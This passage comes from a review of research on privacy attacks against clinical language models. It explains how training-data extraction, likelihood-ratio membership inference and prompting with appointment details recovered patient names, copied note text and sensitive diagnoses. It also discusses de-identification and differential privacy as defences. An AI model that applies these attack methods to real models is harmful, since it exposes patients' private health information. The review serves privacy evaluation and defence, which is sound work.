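The most sophisticated attack adapts one that had worked on GPT-2, a model that writes text one token at a time. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out passages that were much more probable under GPT-2 than under a second measure, such as another language model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, and in the best version of the attack, 67% of candidates were copies. Some copies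 included names and telephone numbers that had appeared in only one training document.

BERT is harder to attack this way because it fills in blanks and doesn't naturally write from start to finish. *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang and Cho, 2019) describes a way to generate text with it. The procedure starts with a row of masks, then repeatedly picks a random position, masks it, and draws a new token from BERT's predictions. The resulting text was more varied than text from GPT, GPT-2's predecessor, but slightly worse in quality.

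Lehman and colleagues used this method to generate 500,000 100-token samples from each of three models. They ranked the names in the samples by how much more probable each was under a clinical model than under ordinary BERT. For Name Insertion, 84 of the top 100 names belonged to patients in the notes, compared with 16 for Regular Base and 34 for ordinary BERT, which can't have memorized any of them.

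The researchers used a clinical model to rank ordinary BERT's names, which could have brought in information from the notes and may partly explain the 34. They also warn that the name-spotting software often picked out ordinary words such as "young" and "date", some of which happened to match patients' names. Even so, a figure as high as 84 suggests that Name Insertion had retained many names.

Among the sentences from Regular Base that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also contained one of that patient's true conditions, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these percentages cover every sentence with a patient's name or only those that also mention some condition.) The figure for Name Insertion was only 4.2%, possibly because its text was poor and contained many names but few conditions.

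Lehman and colleagues could not tell whether the 23.5% came from memorized pairs or from general patterns in which conditions appear in MIMIC-III. The general patterns could easily be enough to explain it. The frequency baseline's A@10 for MedCAT was 0.241, so on average about 24% of the top-ranked common conditions were true of a given patient. A model that wrote common conditions next to names at random might therefore be right about as often as Regular Base. Ordinary BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so it would probably mention typical intensive care conditions less often and get fewer accidental matches.

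### What the researchers advised and released

Lehman and colleagues left open whether such models are safe to share. They had tried mostly simple attacks, and wrote that their results "certainly do not rule out" that better ones would succeed. They had tested only BERT and expected larger models, and models that write text, like GPT-2, to be more likely to leak. Carlini and colleagues had found larger versions of GPT-2 more vulnerable. Names are also unusually rare in MIMIC-III, so a model trained at a hospital whose staff use them more often might retain more. Training choices, such as masking different words each time the model trains on a passage, might also change how much it memorizes.

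Jain and his coauthors advised that, as a precaution, people consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data, such as MIMIC. This is sensible given their findings, because a hospital can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can try new attacks years later.

In April 2021 they released seven of their models on PhysioNet as *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021). Five were trained on the pseudo re-identified notes without further changes, and differed in their starting points and amounts of training. The other two were Name Insertion and Template Only. The release includes each patient's invented name and true conditions, so other researchers can check the results of new attacks. The notes still describe real patients, and only credentialed users who sign the data use agreement can download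 the files.

Lehman later took a stricter position in a paper written without Jain. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) advises against releasing even models trained on MIMIC to the general public without first evaluating how much they leak. The researchers put their own MIMIC-trained models on PhysioNet under the same kind of restricted access, hoping to set a precedent.

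## 2021 to 2026: Later privacy tests of clinical language models

Lehman and colleagues shared their models with credentialed researchers, and other teams soon tried stronger attacks on them. These attacks still recovered few illnesses, but they became much better at identifying which passages a model had been trained on. By 2026 researchers had also tested larger models that write text, and they recovered diagnoses from one of them.

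### Better text from the same model

The text that Lehman's team generated from BERT was clumsy, which might have hidden some of what the model had memorized. In *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, Vakili and Dalianis (2021) used the same Regular Base model but sampled from a wider range of words and revised each passage for 1,500 rounds instead of 500. By most of their measures, the resulting text was closer to real notes.

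The better text revealed little more about patients. About 25% of the sentences that contained a patient's name also mentioned a condition that a patient with that name had, but about 28% mentioned one that the patient did not have. An attacker who trusted these pairs would be wrong slightly more often than right. Many of the correct pairs were also uninformative. About 10% of the sentences that seemed to link a patient to a condition were counted because they contained "Max", which may not have been a name. Ten common conditions, some as vague as "pain", made up most of the conditions in the text. The risk was small but not zero, because Vakili and Dalianis found passages that the model had probably memorized from one patient's note.

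This kind of attack can only find text that the model generates. A model might retain a passage that never appears in 50,000 samples, so a more sensitive test has to start from the passage itself.

### Recognising training text

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a given text or patient was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to measure how well the model predicts a passage and classify well-predicted passages as training data. This often fails because some sentences are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

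Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, corrected for this with a second model, called the reference, which had not trained on the notes. They hid a random 15% of a passage's tokens and added up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct ones. They averaged this total over several random choices of hidden tokens to get a score, E, which is lower when the model finds the passage easier to predict. The attack uses the difference between the two models' scores:

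L = E(clinical model) − E(reference model)

Apart from a constant, L is the logarithm of the ratio of the passage's probability under the reference model to its probability under the clinical model, so the method is called a likelihood-ratio test. If L is below a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the passage was in the training data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a routine sentence from outside the training data scores 5 on the clinical model and 5.5 on the reference model. A sentence full of unusual details is hard for both models to predict, but much less so for the clinical model, which trained on it, so it scores 12 on the clinical model and 20 on the reference. An attacker who looked only at the clinical model's scores would pick the routine sentence, because its score is lower. Subtracting the reference score from the clinical score gives −0.5 for the routine sentence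 and −8 for the unusual one, so a threshold of −3 picks out only the unusual sentence.

On Regular Base, the reference raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.900 for passages of 20 to 60 tokens. With the threshold set to give 10% false positives, the attack identified 79.2% of the training passages of this length, compared with 15.6% for the simple version. On passages of 10 to 20 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.516, which is close to guessing, to 0.830. The reference was a BERT model trained on biomedical articles, but ordinary BERT worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.883 on the longer passages. An attacker who has the clinical model could therefore use a reference that anyone can download.

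Half of the passages in these tests came from the training data, which makes the attack look more useful than it might be in practice. If an attacker checked 10,000 passages and only 100 were from the training data, the same error rates would give about 79 correct alarms and 990 false ones. With a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the attack still found 60.4% of the training passages, which would give about 60 correct alarms and 99 false ones in this example. Combining all of a patient's passages raised the AUC to 0.992.

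The comparison passages came from 89 MIMIC-III patients whose notes, according to the paper's appendix, the models had not trained on. The appendix doesn't explain how these patients were selected. If their notes differed from the training notes in some other way, the attack could have detected that difference instead of memorization. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took the comparison passages from a different collection of medical notes, the simple attack's AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.812, probably because the two collections differ in style.

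The problem is clearer for the Name Insertion model, where the new attack reached an AUC of 0.960. Only the training passages had patients' names added at the start. The clinical model had learned to predict a name there and the reference model had not, so the attack could have succeeded by detecting the added names, even if the clinical model had memorized nothing about particular patients. The result is therefore poor evidence that adding names makes a model leak more.

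Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a hospital used a passage for training. The attacker must already have the passage, including any illness it mentions, so the test would not recover a diagnosis. A match could still reveal that someone was a patient there. An attacker might try to learn more by writing the same sentence with different illnesses and comparing the scores, but Mireshghallah and colleagues did not test this. They caution that a thorough privacy analysis also needs attacks that reconstruct data.

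Membership tests also depend little on names. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on training sentences that contained patients' names, and again after replacing every name with a different one. The AUC fell only from 0.882 to 0.865, so the attack mostly relies on the rest of the sentence. A hospital therefore can't use the attack to measure how much protection replacing names adds. The result also suggests that someone with a patient's original record could detect that a hospital had trained a model on it, even if the hospital had changed the names first.

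In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) compared leakage from different kinds of model. They measured it as the share of training passages that an attack flagged as training data minus the share of other passages it flagged. GPT-2 leaked more than BERT, at up to 7%, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, leaked least. Patients with rarer combinations of diseases tended to be more exposed. None of these attacks used a reference model, so the figures probably understate the risk. The higher leakage from GPT-2 fits what Lehman and colleagues had expected of models that write text.

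### Recovering diagnoses from a larger model

The strongest evidence of leaked diagnoses comes from a model with 9 billion weights, about 80 times as many as the smaller BERT. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general text-generating model, on 378,035 notes from 192 family-medicine practices in the United States. The notes still identified the 26,948 patients, who had an average of 14 notes each.

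The researchers gave the model some facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. They checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. They varied the facts to represent attackers with different amounts of knowledge, such as an acquaintance, a pharmacist or someone who had found an appointment reminder. When a prompt included medications, they removed any that would reveal the diagnosis being tested.

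A model might guess that a patient had depression from age and sex alone, so to find out whether the diagnoses came from memorized notes, they also tested patients whose notes were not in the training data. For each diagnosis, they aimed for four groups of 100 patients: those inside and outside the training data, with and without the diagnosis. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model did better on patients in the training data, the difference probably came from training on their notes. The table shows the AUCs for patients in the training data, and the last column shows how much higher these were, on average, than the AUCs for patients outside it.

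| What the attacker knows | Mean AUC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location | 0.739 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

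Public facts and a name recovered little, as in the 2021 study. Appointment details were much more effective, although they contain no health information. With these details, the AUC was higher for patients in the training data than for those outside it, by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. This implies AUCs of about 0.62 and 0.50 for the patients outside. The two groups were imperfectly matched for HIV, with a noticeably different balance of men and women, but a difference in AUC this large is still hard to explain without memorization.

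Appointment details probably work so well because they appear at the start of each note. Given those details, the model could continue the note much as it had during training. Lehman and colleagues had used an artificial sentence that didn't resemble the notes and contained a name that rarely appeared in them. The two studies also differ in the model's size, type and training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

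The AUCs count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. Outputs did so for 76 of the 200 patients tested from the training data for abortion, and for 62 for HIV, so an attacker would usually learn nothing. Outputs stating that a patient had had an abortion were right 98% of the time, and those stating that a patient had HIV were always right. These percentages would be lower in practice, because about half of the patients tested had the diagnosis. Among the outputs that mentioned abortion, 84% were about patients who had had one, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 84% of the time.

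The researchers used GPT-5 to decide what each note disclosed. A comparison with a person's judgements showed that GPT-5 too often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. A reviewer then checked 1,084 positive classifications that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The published figures include these corrections.

### Copied text and patient information

When the prompt included appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 notes, even though the prompt described only the latest visit. One appointment reminder could therefore help an attacker obtain text from years of visits.

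Much of this text reveals nothing about the patient. Ronaghi and colleagues classified 36% of the copied tokens as template text, such as headings and standard lists of symptoms that a patient doesn't have. They found 45% of the copied passages in more than one patient's notes, and some in the notes of over 8,000 patients. Counting every copied passage as a leak in a privacy test would exaggerate the harm.

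Repetition within one patient's record is more worrying. Doctors often copy part of an old note into a new one, so the model trains on the same details several times. Of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Removing exact duplicates may not solve this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, and that standard methods for removing duplicates leave altered copies in place.

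Ronaghi and colleagues studied one model, trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They present their findings as evidence that serious leakage can occur, and don't claim to know how common it is. They made three passes through the notes in training. The model's errors on other patients' notes were lowest after the first pass and then rose, so a hospital that stopped earlier might have a better model that was also less prone to leak.

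Stopping early would not necessarily prevent memorization, though. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; *Nature Communications*, 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues trained models on 10,000 identifiable inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. For one model, copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. Stopping early enough to reduce the copying would have made the model less accurate.

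Li's team prompted another of the tuned models with part of each training record and found 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 outputs. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. An attacker would need part of the record already, so this test is less realistic than one that starts from an appointment reminder. The names can also belong to doctors, as in one of the paper's examples.

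Further training may not remove what a model has memorized. Li's team found that a medical model trained on clinical guidelines still reproduced much of the same text after they tuned it to answer medical questions. This matters for Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which they tested before any chatbot training. Such training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, but might also make it more likely to answer an attacker's questions.

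Researchers have found weaker leakage in models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without free text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) found that demographic facts revealed little. Longer records led to better predictions, but this could reflect ordinary medical inference. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found that their model disclosed depression no more often for training patients than for others. They recovered random labels attached to training patients' records with an AUC of only 0.549.

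### Is de-identification enough?

In 2021 Lehman and colleagues advised people to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes. The later studies strengthen the case against releasing models trained on identifiable notes. De-identification should make the appointment attack much harder, because a model can't link a diagnosis to a name and date of birth that its training notes don't contain. But de-identification is better treated as a minimum precaution, since it doesn't guarantee safety.

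Li and colleagues read 200 outputs and found 30 pieces of protected information that their detection software had missed. Of these, 23 were patients' genders, which are not among HIPAA's 18 identifiers, so the count overstates the software's errors. The same outputs contained 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use and information about relatives. Li and colleagues conclude that automatic de-identification is necessary but may not be sufficient.

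The details left in a correctly de-identified note can also identify someone. For example, a neighbour could recognise a patient described as a retired lighthouse keeper whose twin daughters are both nurses, and a model that reproduced the note would reveal the rest of it. Ronaghi and colleagues warn that occupation, location, family relationships and medical history can leave sensitive facts recoverable after explicit identifiers are removed. They cite *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), by Jiang and colleagues, which critiques HIPAA's identifier-removal method in light of large language models.

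De-identifying records doesn't stop a model from copying them, either. Li's team tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model whose training data included MIMIC-III, by giving it 50 tokens from a MIMIC-III record. It reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a general model. The copied text would not normally contain a patient's name, but it might contain enough detail for someone who knew the patient to recognize them.

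A hospital could also limit memorization during training with differential privacy, which caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. When Jagannatha and colleagues added enough noise for a strong mathematical guarantee of privacy, their BERT model predicted hospital text worse than BERT had before training on any notes. With much less noise, it predicted the text well and their attacks found little leakage, but the guarantee was too weak to be of much use. Those attacks used no reference model, so a stronger attack might have found more leakage.

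MIMIC's custodians already require researchers to treat models trained on its de-identified notes as sensitive, which seems reasonable given these results. Ronaghi and colleagues recommend that developers test a model against attackers with realistic amounts of knowledge before deciding how to deploy it. They have released the code for this test and suggest that future work apply it to models trained on de-identified notes.
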